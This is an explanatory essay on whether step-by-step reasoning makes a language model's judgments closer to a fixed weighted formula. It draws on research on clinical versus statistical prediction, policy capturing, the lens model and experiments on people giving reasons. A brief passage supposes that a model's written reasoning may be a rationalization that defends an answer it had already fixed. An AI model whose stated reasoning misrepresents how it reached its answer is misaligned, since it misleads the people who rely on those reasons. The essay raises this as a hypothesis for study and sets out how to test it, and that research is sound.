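# Does step-by-step reasoning make a language model's judgments more formula-like?

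## What is a formula-like judgment, and why might reasoning produce one?

Judging a person or a case usually means turning several pieces of information into one answer. A bank uses an applicant's income and repayment record to decide whether to lend, and a psychiatrist uses a page of test scores to diagnose a disorder. Since the 1920s, psychologists have compared fixed rules, which add up the information in the same way for everyone, with the overall impressions that experienced people form after looking at all of it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make the same judgments, and many of them now write out long reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often looks like a careful tally, and it may be one, or it may be a well-written defence of an answer the model would have given anyway.

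### A loan decision

A cue is a piece of information about a case that may bear on the judgment. Suppose a bank scores its loan applicants from 0 to 10 on three cues: income, repayment history and job tenure (how long the applicant has held the present job). The bank multiplies each cue by a weight, a fixed number that expresses how much the cue counts, and adds the results:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × repayment history + 0.2 × job tenure

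Applicant A has scores of 8, 4 and 6, which give a weighted sum of 4.0 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 6.4. Applicant B has scores of 5, 9 and 5, which give 2.5 + 2.7 + 1.0 = 6.2. Under this rule, A is the better risk. A good history can make up for a low income, but only at a fixed rate that is the same for every applicant.

Now a loan officer reads both files and prefers B, because B's 9 for repayment history impresses her. She can give good reasons for her choice, such as that B pays debts on time and that a high income doesn't help a bank if the borrower spends it elsewhere. She may still be using a formula with slightly different weights from the bank's, since moving 0.03 of weight from income to history is enough to put B ahead of A.

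In her next pair of files, applicant C has scores of 6, 4 and 9, and D has 3, 9 and 8. This time D's low income alarms her and she picks C, which is again a defensible choice. But C differs from D exactly as A differs from B, with three more points on income, five fewer on history and one more on tenure. Any weighted sum that puts B above A must therefore put D above C, so no fixed set of weights reproduces both of her decisions.

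A judgment is formula-like when a fixed rule over the cues reproduces it closely across cases. The rule does not have to be a weighted sum. "Refuse anyone with an income below 4, and otherwise go by history" is also a fixed rule, and it fits everything the officer has done so far. But a rule with enough exceptions and thresholds can fit any handful of choices, so it makes sense to start with the weighted sum and check how closely it fits, usually by estimating the weights from many decisions with a regression.

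### Formulas against experts

Psychologists use the term "mechanical combination" when an explicit rule combines the cues, and "clinical combination" when a person combines them in their head. The word "clinical" comes from clinical psychology, where the dispute over the two methods began, but it also applies in other fields, such as when a loan officer judges an application. The best-known comparison is Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which collected about 20 studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcomes. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula was at least as accurate as the experts in every study.

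One of the early studies they describe compared how well college counsellors and an equation predicted students' grades. The equation used two cues, an aptitude test and high-school grades. The counsellors had both of those, plus further test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. They did about as well as the equation for female students and worse for male students.

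The cues in a formula can be subjective impressions as well as hard numbers. A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia used a formula with 30 cues, some as vague as a psychiatrist's reading of the patient's character. The researcher set the weights by judgment, and only the adding-up was mechanical. The formula picked out 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff, who judged each patient as a whole, picked out 52% of them.

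Grove and Meehl also report on a much larger collection of 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in roughly half of them (a gap such as 60% correct against 50%), the two were about equally accurate in roughly half, and the experts were more accurate in 8. These results are less one-sided than people sometimes imply when they cite this literature, but the experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never less. The gap is large for hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 17 studies of work and academic selection and found that mechanical combination improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%.

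The formulas discussed so far were built by someone other than the judge, often from known outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, instead derived formulas from the judges' own ratings. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient looked. Each profile consisted of 11 scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. He then compared the psychologist's ratings and the resulting formula's ratings with the diagnoses.

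On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated .28 with the truth (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), and the models' scores correlated .31. The gain was small but appeared for 25 of the 29 psychologists. It also mostly held up when Goldberg built the models on a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest. In 79% of those comparisons, the model did better than the psychologist it was based on. Clinicians had believed that the pattern of the whole profile mattered for this task and that adding up single scores would miss it.

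Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians are inconsistent. A clinician "has his days", gets tired or bored, and does not rate the same profile the same way twice. The fitted weights capture the clinician's usual policy without this random variation. Goldberg's result for the average rating of all 29 psychologists fits this explanation. Averaging had already cancelled out much of the variation, and a model of the average did no better than the average itself (.33 for the model, .35 for the average).

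The model may work for reasons other than the judge's expertise. If it works because it distils that expertise, its weights should predict better than random ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes reports testing this with his colleague Corrigan. For each of five tasks, they drew 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only the direction in which each cue counted. They also tried weighting all the cues equally, after putting them on a common scale. The figures below are average correlations with the true outcome.

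| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

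Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better than either on every task. The precise weights hardly matter, at least over a large set of cases, because sums with different weights rank most cases alike. They can still decide close calls, as when equal weights put B ahead of A by 19 points to 18. In Dawes's view, people know which cues to look at and whether each should raise or lower the score, but they combine the cues badly. He cites a study in which doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

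Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 72% for the models built from their judgments. But when Goldberg reanalysed the data with the financial ratios rescaled, 72% of the models outperformed their officers. The case is hard to settle because the result depends on how the ratios are scaled.

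The ellipse task in the last row shows that a weighted sum can closely match values that came from a different calculation. The experimenters computed the true values by multiplying the cues in pairs, yet an equal-weight sum of the cues correlated .97 with them. Dawes makes the same point about people, arguing that a linear model may predict a judge's decisions very well even if the judge never computed a weighted sum. Calling a judgment formula-like therefore describes the decisions without saying how the judge reached them.

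### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard objection to sticking with a formula. An equation predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The equation has no weight for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data behind it, and any sensible person would ignore its prediction. Similarly, in the loan case, A's file might contain a note that her employer closed down yesterday. The 6.4 would then be worthless, because her 8 for income is based on a salary she no longer gets.

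People tend to see exceptions like the broken leg too often. Kuncel and colleagues describe how a judge will count past achievements heavily for one job candidate and lightly for the next, on a hunch that this candidate is special. Such hunches could add accuracy that fixed weights can't, but in the research they cite, the gain is typically zero or very small. That gain is an average, though, and a fact that turns up in one file in a thousand barely changes an average, even if noticing it saves the bank a lot of money. A judge who never departs from the formula will lend to A even after her employer has closed. A formula-like judgment can therefore be wrong, though the evidence favours judging this way in ordinary cases.

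### What a language model does when it reasons

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes each token from all the text before it, including the user's question and what it has already written. A direct answer contains only the model's verdict. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, either because the user asked for them or because it was trained to write them. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought by default, largely by rewarding chains that end in a correct answer to math or programming problems.

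Because each token depends on the text before it, a chain of thought can change the answer. A model asked for a single word has to get from six numbers to "A" or "B" within the computation that produces that word, and any weighing it does there is unwritten. If the model first writes out the products and the totals, 6.4 and 6.2, it only has to compare the two totals to produce the final word. But the answer also depends on the earlier text when that text is a poorer basis for judgment. If the chain of thought opens with the remark that B's repayment record stands out, every later sentence and the answer depend on that remark.

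Users seldom provide the weights, either. A user is more likely to provide two loan application letters and ask whom to lend to. For its judgments to follow a formula, the model then has to pick out the cues, decide how much each one counts, and use the same cues and weights for the next pair of letters.

### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that writing makes the judgment more mechanical. To write about the applicants, the model has to name their income, history and tenure, which makes it harder to overlook the other two because of a striking 9 on one. If so, the model's choices after reasoning should be closer to a single weighted sum than its direct answers are, and a model that picks B over A should also pick D over C. The Hodgkin's study suggests how this could fail. The doctors recorded the cues well but didn't use them in their overall ratings, and a model could likewise list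 every cue and still judge by impression.

The second hypothesis is that the model's answer is already fixed when it first processes the case, and the reasoning it then writes justifies that answer without having produced it. Psychologists call this rationalization. If it occurs, the stated reasons should change to fit the choice, so the model would cite repayment history as decisive when it picks B and income when it picks C. Removing the reasoning should leave most of the choices unchanged. Testing this requires experiments that alter the reasoning, since a fluent rationale reads the same whether it led to the answer or was written to defend it.

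The two are partly compatible. As far as anyone knows, Goldberg's psychologists judged by impression, yet a weighted sum predicted their ratings well. A model could likewise settle on an answer at once, defend it afterwards, and still be quite formula-like. Reasoning could also make judgments less formula-like, if a model with more room to write treats many cases as exceptions. The effect may also depend on the task. When the cues are numbers in a table, a model can write out the weighted sum and take its answer from that. Two application letters provide no such numbers, so a first impression can much more easily determine the answer before the model starts weighing the cues.

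## How can one tell whether a judgment follows a weighted formula?

No fixed set of weights could produce both of the loan officer's choices, but people make mistakes, and two pairs of files are little evidence. Measuring how closely a judge follows a formula requires many cases. It also requires deciding what to measure, because "judging by formula" can refer to at least five different properties.

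One sign of a weighted formula is a good linear fit, which means that some weighted sum of the cues comes close to the judge's answers. Another is repeatability, or giving the same answer when the same case comes up again. A third is stable weights, so that a point of income counts as much in a strong loan application as in a weak one. A fourth is trading cues off against each other, so that a good history makes up for a low income, rather than relying on a single cue. The last is explicit calculation, where the judge writes down the products and the total. Four imaginary loan officers illustrate how a judge can show some of these signs but not others.

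| Loan officer | Good linear fit | Same answer on repetition | Stable weights | Trade-offs | Written calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at income | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rejects incomes below 4, otherwise goes by history | Moderate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uses the bank's weights in her head, with random slips | Depends on the slips | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes out a sum for every file, but changes the weights | Often | Not always | No | Yes | Yes |

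The last officer is the hardest to detect. Suppose she gives income a weight of 0.5 and history 0.3 in half of her files, swaps those two weights in the other half, and always gives tenure 0.2. If the cues are uncorrelated and have equal variance, her scores still correlate about .97 with a single formula that gives income and history 0.4 each and tenure 0.2. A language model whose chain of thought contains many multiplications could likewise be making up new weights for each case.

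Repeatable answers can also be misleading evidence that a model follows a formula. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so it will give nearly the same answer to the same file no matter how it uses the cues.

### Policy capturing

Researchers estimate a judge's weights with policy capturing, which, according to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), uses repeated judgments of objects whose cues vary. The researcher first constructs the cases. For example, if income, history and tenure can each be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, using every combination once gives 125 loan files in which the three cues are unrelated. In real files, people with long tenure tend to earn more, so it is hard to tell which of the two a judge is responding to.

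The judge then rates every file, say from 0 to 100, in random order. A regression finds the weights that bring the following sum as close as possible to the ratings, by minimizing the squared errors:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × history + b₃ × tenure + error

The fitted weights are b₁, b₂ and b₃. If the cues come in different units, such as euros and years, the researcher first puts them on a common scale so that the weights are comparable. For yes-or-no decisions, the researcher can estimate the weights with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes. Weller and Barkett (2026) used logistic regression in *Whose Alignment?* to estimate the cue weights of language models that judged human-rights cases and credit applications.

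Linear consistency, R_s, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the fitted sum. It comes out too high on the cases used to fit the weights, because a regression also fits chance patterns in the data. With nine cues and 100 cases, even random ratings would give an R_s of about .30. The researcher therefore sets some cases aside, fits the weights to the rest, and checks how well those weights predict the judge's ratings on the held-out cases.

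An early demonstration is Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. Weighted sums correlated .95 with the first judge's ratings and .83 with the second's, and the correlations were similar on a further sample (.94 and .84). When the judges rated the same profiles again several days later, the first judge's two sets of ratings correlated .88 and the second's .84.

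A judge who rates the same case differently on different occasions can't match a formula perfectly, so Hoffman divided each fit by the square root of the judge's repeat correlation. This correction raises the first judge's figure to 1.00, which means that a weighted sum accounted for everything repeatable in his ratings. It raises the second judge's figure only to .91. About 18% of the variance in his ratings was neither noise nor explained by a weighted sum, so he was reliably doing something else with the information.

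This correction matters a lot for the question about reasoning. If a model's R_s rises when it reasons, the model may have moved closer to a weighted sum, or it may have applied the same policy with fewer random errors. To tell which happened, we need repeated judgments of the same case as well as R_s.

### The lens model

So far nothing has depended on whether the judge is right. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model brings in the truth by treating it as a second thing that the cues predict. Income and history are related to whether an applicant will repay, and also to what the loan officer thinks. The judge sees the truth only through the cues, as if through a lens, and does well if the two sides match. In the 1960s researchers turned this into an equation:

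r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define the terms as follows.

- r_a, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- R_e, environmental predictability, is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum that best predicts it.
- R_s is the judge's linear consistency, as above.
- G, matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums, the one fitted to the truth and the one fitted to the judge.
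- C is the correlation between the errors of the two sums, that is, between the part of the truth and the part of the judgments that weighted sums miss.

C is positive when a judge notices something valid that the sum leaves out, such as the note that applicant A's employer has closed. The two square roots give the size of the parts left over, so C matters less as the judge becomes more linear.

Suppose that the bank's weights (0.5 on income, 0.3 on history and 0.2 on tenure) best predict repayment, and that the cues are again unrelated and equally spread. A loan officer who swaps the weights of income and history has a G of about .9. An officer who puts 0.1 on income, 0.3 on history and 0.6 on tenure has a G of about .6. With R_e at .8 and C at .2, the equation gives the following results.

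| G | R_s | First term | Second term | Achievement, r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | .7 | .504 | .086 | .59 |
| .9 | .9 | .648 | .052 | .70 |
| .6 | .9 | .432 | .052 | .48 |

In the second row, the officer applies the same weights more consistently than in the first and is more accurate. In the third row, she is as consistent as in the second but uses poor weights, and she is less accurate than in the first. A judge can thus become more formula-like and less accurate. In this example, raising R_s from .7 to .9 no longer improves accuracy if G falls below about .75.

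Karelaia and Hogarth collected 259 task settings from 78 papers on human judgment. On average, achievement was .55, matching (G) .81, environmental predictability .79, linear consistency (R_s) .80 and C only .05. G and R_s correlated .42, so people tended to use better weights in settings where they were more consistent.

But in one of their comparisons, the more consistent judgments were less accurate. Among tasks with more than three cues, some gave people the cue values and others left people to work them out. People who were given the values were more consistent (.83 against .75), but they matched the truth less well (.67 against .80) and had lower achievement (.46 against .62). These were different studies of different tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that giving people the values made their judgments worse. Language models can show the same pattern, as in the credit decisions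 that Weller and Barkett collected, which were highly predictable from the cues but right only about half the time.

### Predicting a judgment without describing it

Hoffman cautioned that his regressions could reproduce a judge's ratings without describing how the judge reached them. Suppose that the formula X + Y reproduces the ratings perfectly, where X and Y are two positive scores. The formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) also reproduces them perfectly, because the two formulas always give the same number. The formulas describe different calculations, and no set of ratings could show which one the judge performs, or whether the judge performs either.

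Hoffman called the regression a "paramorphic representation" of judgment, meaning that it captures some properties of the judge but leaves the underlying process open. The term comes from mineralogy, where calcite that has formed from aragonite is called a paramorph of it. Both minerals are calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so the chemical formula describes either one correctly without distinguishing between them.

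Suppose the officer who rejects incomes below 4 scores rejected applicants 0 and gives everyone else their history score. If income and history are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 10, a weighted sum correlates .82 with her scores, about the average linear consistency of the people in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. The regression gives income a weight of 0.72 and history a weight of 0.60, as if she were trading one off against the other, but she rejects every applicant with an income of 3, however good their history. A second officer who really did use a weighted sum, but with enough random slips that her first and second ratings of the same files correlated only .64, would have an R_s of .80. Asking both officers to rate the same files twice would tell them apart, because the first officer's scores never change.

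Hoffman also describes a counselling psychologist, "Psychologist D", who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D said in an interview that he looked for patterns. He said he mostly ignored scores near the average and read two pairs of scales jointly, so that one score in a pair mattered only if the other was also extreme. A researcher built a model from this description, with extra weight on extreme scores and products for the paired scales. Its output correlated .88 with D's ratings, compared with .91 for a plain weighted sum of the scores.

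The example doesn't quite establish that D was wrong about himself, because the researcher had to choose exact curves and products to stand for D's loose description, and other choices might have fitted better. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyzes data that Paul Meehl had collected, in which clinicians judged mental disorder from personality-test profiles, and argues that earlier searches for nonlinear judgment failed because they lacked good nonlinear models. Models that included how widely the scores in a profile were scattered fitted the clinicians' judgments better than the linear model did, so the weighted sum's good record depends partly on which models it is compared with.

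Another approach is to record the judge thinking aloud. Einhorn, Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz (1979), in *Linear Regression and Process-Tracing Models of Judgment*, compared a regression with a model built from think-aloud records of the same judge. Such records tend to look like a series of conditional steps, such as checking one score and, if it is high, looking at another. The regression has no steps. They argued that the two can still be consistent accounts of one process, because the regression summarizes how cues make up for each other over many cases, while the record shows which cue the judge attends to and when. Their view fits the imaginary officer well enough, since her rule has two steps and the weights of 0.72 and 0.60 are a fair summary of their average effect.

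A language model's chain of thought can be read as a think-aloud record, but it may be a rationalization, and the weights it states can differ from the fitted ones. Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, which Hoffman couldn't do with a psychologist. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) divides the judge's side of the lens into two steps, encoding a text's cues in internal states and turning those states into an answer. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models to detect whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The classifiers separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. A regression on the answers alone would have shown that the models used the cues poorly, but not that their internal states contained the information.

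### Reasoning on and reasoning off

An experiment can isolate the effect of reasoning by running one trained model on the same cases with reasoning switched on and off. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary chatbot doesn't isolate this effect, because the two also differ in their training and often in their size and developer. Each case goes into a fresh conversation, and the model answers it several times in each condition.

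Repeating each question lets the experimenter separate noise from policy. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, asks a model each question ten times and measures its "decisiveness", which is the share of the more frequent answer, averaged over all questions. A model that picks A seven times out of ten scores .7 on that question. The study also measures how much the choices change when the options appear in a different order. Any loan experiment should include this check, because a model that tends to choose whichever applicant comes first is using a cue that isn't in the files.

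With these data, the experimenter fits one set of weights to the direct answers and another to the reasoned ones, and tests both on held-out cases. The experimenter can then use the weights from the direct answers to predict the reasoned answers. If these weights predict the reasoned answers as well as the reasoned answers' own weights do, reasoning has not changed the policy and has at most made the model apply it more consistently. If they predict clearly worse, the policy has changed.

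The other properties need their own tests. If file A differs from file B exactly as C differs from D, comparing the model's judgments of the two pairs tests whether the weights are stable. Files with one terrible score and otherwise excellent scores test for trade-offs. Testing for written calculation requires reading the chains of thought, counting how many contain a sum, and checking whether the answers that follow those sums fit a single formula better than the other answers do.

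Switching reasoning off often changes the form of the answer too. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), for example, requires the model to reply with only the letter of its choice when reasoning is off, but to think step by step and finish with a set sentence naming the letter when reasoning is on. Any difference between the conditions could therefore come partly from the format. Some prompts in the same experiment also list the model's previous choices. A policy-capturing study should leave these out unless the researcher wants to treat them as another cue.

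*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) varies reasoning and answer format separately, on a task where a model has to choose the right action under a company's policy. With single-token answers, reasoning improved the results by 21.8 percentage points on a second version of the test, in line with the first. The effects of format were less consistent. Without reasoning, single-token answers were 12.4 points better at catching the cases that called for a tool on the first version, but only 2.6 points better on the second, with a margin of error that included zero. Researchers who tested only one format, once, could easily have mistaken a chance result like this for an effect of reasoning.

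### What can spoil the fitted weights

The oldest problem is that cues in natural situations are usually correlated. As Adelman, Dhami and Kaufmann (2025) point out in *Vicarious Mediation and Vicarious Functioning*, this makes them partly interchangeable. A judge can use income in one file and tenure in the next and reach much the same result, while the regression has to split the weight between them. The resulting weights can be badly misleading. In an example Hoffman discusses, one cue correlates .40 with the judgments, a second correlates zero with them, and the two cues correlate .71 with each other. The regression gives the first cue a weight of .80 and the second a weight of −.57, and it would do so even if the judge had never seen the second cue.

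Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each fitted weight by that cue's correlation with the judgments, then divide by the square of the overall fit. In the example, this gives 1.00 for the first cue and 0 for the second. Building cases with unrelated cues avoids the problem but makes the cases less realistic. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, 62% of the laboratory studies used unrelated cues and none of the field studies did. An applicant with thirty years in the same job and almost no income is useful for a regression, but a language model may treat such a file as a mistake or a special case.

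A model that gives nearly every case the same answer scores almost perfectly on repeatability, but its answers show almost nothing about how it combines cues. In Weller and Barkett's credit experiment, half of the 600 applicants in the comparison were good risks, but the model DeepSeek-v3.2 rated only 5.5% of the 600 as good, which left 33 approvals from which to estimate the weights of 20 cues. After being told in the prompt that it approved too few applicants, another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, approved 99.5% of them, so the researchers left its weights out of that comparison.

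The share of yes answers also changes the apparent fit. Suppose a judge computes a weighted sum without error and approves everyone above a cutoff. If the sums follow a bell curve and the judge approves half of the applicants, the yes-or-no answers correlate .80 with the sums. If the judge approves only 5.5%, the correlation drops to .49, though the judge follows the formula exactly in both cases. So if reasoning merely makes a model stricter, R_s can fall even if the model weighs the cues as before. Logistic regression is less affected by this than a plain correlation. Ratings from 0 to 100 also help, as long as the model uses the whole scale.

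Reasoning may also change how much the answers vary. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) has a model play many raters and measures how far they disagree. The study turns the model's thinking off, on the ground that reasoning tends to shrink the spread of answers. If that also holds for loan files, the conditions with and without reasoning will differ in spread, apart from any difference in weights.

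The remaining problem is sampling noise, which distorts the measures more when each question is repeated only a few times. A model that chooses between A and B by pure chance should have a decisiveness of .50, but with ten answers per question its measured decisiveness will average about .62, because ten random choices seldom split five and five. Averaging answers also raises R_s. Suppose a model follows a weighted sum with enough random variation that its R_s is .80 on single answers. The average of ten answers per case would have an R_s of .97. An experimenter who averaged ten direct answers per case but, to save compute, collected only one long chain of thought could conclude that reasoning makes the model less formula-like, even though the policy and the noise were the same in both conditions.

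## What does deliberating do to the way people weigh cues?

Social psychologists studied the effects of reasoning on people's judgments long before anyone could switch reasoning on and off in a language model. They asked one group to think about why they liked or disliked something before rating it, and asked another group only to rate it. Most of these experiments compare only the two groups' ratings or choices. In one pair of experiments, the researchers also fitted weights to each person's ratings. Those two experiments provide the most direct human evidence on whether reasoning brings a judgment closer to a formula.

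### Reasons and unstable weights

In *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996) asked people how much they liked each of 64 cartoon faces. The faces varied in six features with two versions each, such as a straight or crooked nose. Half of the participants had to think about their reasons for liking each face before they rated it. A second experiment used 60 photographs from a college yearbook. The photographs had no predefined features, so the researchers used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items so that similar ones lie close together, and took the six dimensions of that arrangement as cues. In both experiments, they regressed each person's ratings on the six cues.

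The people who analysed their reasons weighted the cues more variably and less consistently than those who didn't. If putting a judgment into words made it more mechanical, they should have weighted the cues more consistently.

The inconsistency could hide a subtler rule, for example that a crooked nose matters only on a round face. *Featural processing in face preferences* (Halberstadt, Goldstone and Levine, 2003) reports that adding combinations of features to the regressions on the earlier data did not improve the fit, so a plain weighted sum described the ratings as well as those more complicated rules did.

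Unstable weights can also make a judge seem to use more cues. Suppose someone rates cartoon faces by the nose alone. Searching for reasons then leads her to rate a random half of the faces by the mouth instead. The regression now gives the nose and mouth equal weight, and her R_s drops from 1 to .71, although she still considers only one feature of each face.

Repeating a judgment seems to have a different effect from giving reasons for it. In their 2003 experiments, Halberstadt and colleagues had students rate the same 32 cartoon faces six times, and other students rate 27 blended photographs eight times, without asking for reasons. Over the rounds, single features came to predict the ratings better, but combinations of features did not. Most of the increase came from the feature that already mattered most to each student, although this pattern was marginally significant for the photographs.

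The measure behind this result compares a feature's effect with the leftover variation in the ratings. Like R_s, it therefore also rises when someone just makes fewer random errors, and in that case it rises most for the strongest feature. Under either explanation, practice alone moved the ratings closer to a simple sum.

### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Timothy Wilson, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, had proposed that giving reasons disturbs a judgment because it shifts weight towards features that are easy to name and away from those that are harder to name. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) illustrates this with a painting by Monet. Someone likes the painting at first sight and then has to say why. The easiest things to say may be that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is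 a dull subject. The viewer doesn't mention whatever caused the liking, because it is harder to put into words. The viewer then takes the stated reasons at face value and decides that the painting isn't so good after all.

This is the reverse of rationalization, since the judgment changes to fit the reasons. Wilson and his colleagues accept that people often rationalize. They expect people to change their minds mainly when they know little about the subject, have feelings and beliefs that conflict, or happen to have a contrary reason in mind.

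They tested part of this account with 43 women students and five posters. Two posters showed paintings, one by Monet and one by Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous pictures of animals. Before rating the posters, 22 of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw away the written reasons, which gave the students little cause to stand by them. Each student then chose a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room.

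| | Wrote about their studies | Wrote down reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the paintings (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Took a painting home | 20 of 21 | 14 of 22 |

About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned the students to ask whether they had hung the poster up, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. Those who had written reasons were less satisfied than the others, although both groups had liked their posters equally on the day they chose them. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the students had returned to their old weights, so some no longer cared for the poster they had chosen.

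That explanation best fits the eight students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster. But the students who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than the control students who took one. Perhaps they had picked a painting that didn't suit them, but the groups are too small to tell. Five ratings per student are also too few to fit weights to, so the shift in weights is an inference from the changed preferences.

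The best-known experiments on this question compare people's preferences with expert opinion. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste several brands of strawberry jam that experts had also rated. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who just rated them. Those who gave no reasons agreed with the experts fairly well, with a correlation of .55 according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, a blog post that retells the experiment from a popular book.

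In the second experiment, 243 students chose among college courses, and the "experts" were students who had already evaluated those courses. Some participants analysed their reasons. Others had to evaluate every attribute of every course, which is closer to how a careful person might approach a loan application. Both groups' choices matched the experts' evaluations less closely than a control group's did.

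Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each failure. Analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, as in the Monet example. Evaluating every attribute can instead make the options look more alike, because each course turns out to have good and bad points. This can do harm even if the weights don't change. If someone's scores for the best and worst courses move closer together while the random variation in those scores stays the same, chance will decide more of the choices.

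Wilson concedes that agreement with experts is a questionable standard for jam, since nobody is wrong to prefer a brand that experts dislike. Sports results are a better standard. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict games in the round of sixteen of the American college championship. Those who had analysed their reasons predicted less accurately than those who hadn't. Wilson and two colleagues had earlier found that giving reasons changed the political views of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. The basketball result suggests that knowing a subject doesn't always protect people's judgments from the effects of analysing reasons, though some of those experts may have overrated themselves.

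Giving reasons can also reduce a distortion. Hodges, in *Reasons for the Referent*, gave students pairs of candidates for student government, or pairs of courses, that shared some features and differed in others. People comparing two such options tend to overweight whatever is unique to the second one. If A and B have the same strengths but different weaknesses, B's weaknesses count for more because B came second, whereas a sensible formula would ignore the order. Students who listed reasons before rating the options showed less of this effect, apparently because they considered what was unique about both.

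Hodges's result can fit Wilson's account. A candidate's unique features are already in words, so asking for reasons sends people back to information they had neglected. Most of what matters about a painting or a jam was never in words. If this explanation is right, giving reasons should help most when the cues come as a written list, but none of these experiments tested the same cues in both written and nonverbal form.

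### Thinking aloud and explaining

Wilson's students had to explain their feelings. In 1980, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished this kind of explaining from reporting thoughts as they occur. A person who thinks aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 might say "four times six is 24, carry the two", because those words are already going through his mind. Speaking slows him down but doesn't change the steps. If he also has to explain why he carries the two, he must come up with thoughts he wouldn't otherwise have had, and these can affect what he does next.

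In a 2011 meta-analysis, Fox, Ericsson and Best reviewed 94 studies that compared people who talked while working with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on accuracy, but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it on average.

This improvement contrasts with the jam result, but much of this research uses puzzles and other problems with a correct solution, where someone who has to justify a step may notice that it is wrong, whereas liking a jam involves no steps to check. The meta-analysis therefore supports Ericsson and Simon's claim that explaining changes thinking, but whether the change helps depends on the task. It also means that the instability Levine and his colleagues found applies to explaining, and is not evidence that people's weights shift when they only think aloud.

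### Engineers who wrote their own formulas

None of these participants had to commit to a rule. The best evidence on people who did comes from Kenneth Hammond's team at the University of Colorado, which asked experts to judge the same cases by eye and by formula. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues recruited 21 highway engineers for about 20 hours each and described the study in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), a technical report that preceded their better-known 1987 article.

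The engineers judged 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado for beauty, safety and traffic capacity. They did so in three ways:

- From film strips of the road, which showed a large and unspecified number of cues at once. The researchers expected this to induce intuition. Each road took about a minute.
- From bar graphs of eight to ten measured cues, such as lane width and curves per mile. The researchers expected a mixture of intuition and analysis. Each road took about 19 seconds.
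- By writing a formula that would work for any two-lane rural road, with the same cues as in the bar graphs. Most of the engineers spent a little under an hour on each formula.

Every engineer saw the films first and wrote the formulas last, with at least a week between stages. Hammond's team fixed the order because earlier research had found that explicit analysis affects later intuitive judgments, but not the reverse. This order meant that any benefit from practice would have favored the formulas.

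The formulas were perfectly consistent by design, unlike the judgments from films and graphs. To check how well each engineer had carried out his own intentions, the researchers used his recorded explanations to reconstruct the formula he had meant to write. They then correlated its answers with those of the formula he handed in.

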